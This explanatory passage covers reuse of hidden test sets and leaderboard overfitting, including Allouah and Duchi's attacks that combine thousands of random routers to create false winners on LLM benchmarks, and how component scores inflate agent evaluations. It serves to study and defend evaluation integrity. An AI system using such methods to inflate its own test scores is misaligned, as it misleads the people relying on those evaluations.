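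A fixed step can be too large late in a competition and too small early on. Blum and Hardt's second version sets the step automatically, by requiring each new submission to beat the old best by at least one standard error of the paired difference. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the method does competitors little harm, but it doesn't show whether the method prevents overfitting in practice, because this competition had little overfitting to begin with.

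The guarantee also weakens when a participant holds several accounts, because each account gets its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test size sufficient to control the error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

For the shop, a more serious drawback is that the published score never falls. If version 6 scored 50% because its search tool returned last year's policy, the developers would still see 80%. The Ladder suits a competition, where only the best entry counts, but a team that wants to catch regressions has to use its hidden test to check whether a new version is worse than the last.

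### Remade tests and old competitions

Researchers checked whether reuse had made the best-known machine learning benchmarks worthless, as the boosting attack suggests it could, by building new test sets as similar as possible to the old ones. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) did this for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the work to ImageNet and found falls of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

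The pattern of these falls suggests that tuning to the old test did not cause them. Newer models had been developed after many more looks at that test, so tuning should have made their scores fall the most. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. The 2019 paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder.

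*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards.

Similarity between models is one explanation. Another, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it.

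Agent tests are much smaller than ImageNet, so ImageNet's good record is weak evidence that a small agent test can be reused as much. The ImageNet test that Mania and colleagues studied has 50,000 images. If 10,000 equally good, independent models took it, the best score would be inflated by less than 1 percentage point. If they took a test with 100 tasks, the best score could be inflated by as much as 19 points.

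### More than one way to be best

The Ladder assumes a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi study benchmarks with several criteria, such as different tasks, safety and cost, which people weight differently. In their setting, a developer submits a model and someone specifies a set of weights, and both choices can depend on all the earlier answers. The holder replies with only the best score so far under those weights. Allouah and Duchi ask how large the test must be for all these replies to be close to the truth.

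One of their examples has two criteria and three models. Here it is as three versions of the shop's agent, with failure rates, so lower is better:

| Version | Refunds failed | Address changes failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If only the average counts, the second version sets a record and the third doesn't, so a Ladder would publish nothing new about the third. But for someone who cares only about address changes, the third version is a new best, at 10% instead of 40%. The holder then has to publish a number for it, and that number includes any luck it had on the hidden tasks.

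How much a test leaks therefore depends on how many submissions in a row can each beat all earlier ones by a clear margin under some set of weights. Allouah and Duchi call this number the frontier capacity. With one ranking it is small, because a score can't keep improving by a clear margin for long. With arbitrary weights, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, each of k submissions can be the best under some set of weights, and the holder reveals something about each of them.

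The table shows how the required test size then grows, at a fixed accuracy, if the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000:

| What the holder publishes | Growth in test size | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, with a fixed number of criteria | log k | 2 times |
| Best scores, with enough criteria and the best possible method | √k | 10 times |
| Every exact score, under a boosting attack | k | 100 times |

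These are worst cases, and the growth rates leave out constants that may be large, so they can't be used to calculate how big a real test should be. Publishing less doesn't necessarily help. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k growth remains even if the holder names only the winner under each set of weights. An attacker can submit models in pairs, one with a known score and one with an unknown score. Each winner shows which score is higher, so repeated comparisons narrow down the unknown score.

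Restricting the weights helps. If people may rank models on only one criterion at a time, frontier capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria rather than exponentially.

### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks to see whether this matters on real data. For each benchmark, they picked two existing models that tended to fail on different questions. They then made thousands of "routers", each with its own random rule for choosing which of the two models answers each question. This took very little compute, because they could look up each model's stored results instead of running it.

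They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's total only when it set a new record. With richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. In both cases, the attacker then built a final router that sent each question to whichever model most of the promising routers had chosen.

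A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on a separate set of held-out ones. The researchers ran 250 trials on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners with richer feedback | False winners with a single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% |
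| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% |

On average, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials with richer feedback and in 49% with a single score. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions.

Richer feedback helped the attacker mainly by revealing many more scores. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the scores of about 1,000 random routers per trial with richer feedback, and about two with single-score feedback. On HELM Lite, the random routers almost never set a record, so the single-score attacker had nothing to combine, which explains the 1%. The other three benchmarks show that single-score feedback isn't safe against a determined attacker either.

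Allouah and Duchi also tried publishing only improvements larger than a set margin. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin reduced false winners to 67% with richer feedback and 8% with a single score. But larger margins also hide real improvements.

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, nearly all of them random, and built the last one purely to exploit the feedback. Nobody develops models this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains hold up on fresh questions. Real models may also be so alike that few of them are ever the best under any weights, which would make the worst case rare.

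### Component scores from a hidden test

Separate scores for the parts of an agent carry the same risk, though this is an inference, not one of Allouah and Duchi's results. If the shop's test holder reports separate scores on the hidden test for search, refunds and tone, each score is a criterion in their sense. The developers can weight the scores however they like, and a version that is worse overall can still be the best at search.

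When developers can see component scores, they can inflate an agent's overall score without attacking the test, by combining the best-scoring version of each component. Suppose the shop's 100 hidden conversations fall into five groups of 20, and each group depends on a different component. The developers try ten equally good versions of each component, so every agent they could build has a true pass rate of 80%. Assume also that each version gives the same results every time it runs.

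- If they see only totals and keep the best of ten agents, its hidden score will be about 86% on average.
- If they see the five slice scores and combine the best-scoring version of each component, the new agent will score about 93%.

In both cases, real customers get the right result 80% of the time. Choosing by slice scores doubles the inflation because each slice has only 20 tasks, which makes its score noisier, and because the developers choose five times instead of once.

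Real components are less separate than this, and real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain would usually be genuine. Ten versions submitted by a team are also far fewer than 32,768 random routers. But programs that rewrite harnesses, such as Meta-Harness, resemble the attack more than human developers do, because they try dozens of versions and use all the feedback they get. If such a program received component scores from a hidden test, the reassuring experience with image benchmarks would probably be a poor guide.

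### Diagnosing on one set and deciding on another

The shop's protocol already separates diagnosis from decisions, because developers see everything in a development set but only a total score from the hidden set. The holder of the hidden set can reveal even less by reporting only a pass or a fail.

Dwork and colleagues describe SparseValidate, a method for yes-or-no answers that limits both the number of questions and the number of times the rarer answer can occur. The shop could apply it by setting a pass mark of 80% and ending testing after the first pass. An agent that truly passes 70% of conversations has a 1.7% chance of reaching 80% on 100 hidden ones. Until a version passes, the developers learn only that each one failed, which can't help them choose between changes. With 20 submissions of that quality, the chance that any of them passes is therefore at most 33%, however the developers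 respond to the failures. With five submissions, it is at most 8%.

Developers who see only a total score learn very little when something goes wrong. If the agent passes on the development set and fails on the hidden one, they know that the development set is missing something, but not what. A total can also hide a regression in a small part of the test set. And a buyer who cares mainly about refunds can't choose between two agents by their totals.

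The holder can avoid some of this loss by requiring a minimum score on each slice as well as on the total, while still telling the developers only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the agent has fallen from 80% to 40% on one of the five slices. Its true total is 72%, so it would pass a mark of 70% on the total more than two times in three. If the holder also requires at least 60% on every slice, the agent would pass on the weak slice only 6% of the time. A sound agent would fail the extra requirement about 5% of the time, which is tolerable.

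When the developers need to know more, the holder can give them whole conversations, with the traces, and retire those conversations from the hidden test. This helps them diagnose failures far better than a slice score does, and it leaks nothing about the remaining conversations if the holder picks the released ones at random. If she released only the failures, the agent would already pass the remaining conversations, and its next score would be too high. Twenty random conversations from an agent that passes 80% will contain about four failures to study, and the holder then has to write twenty replacements.
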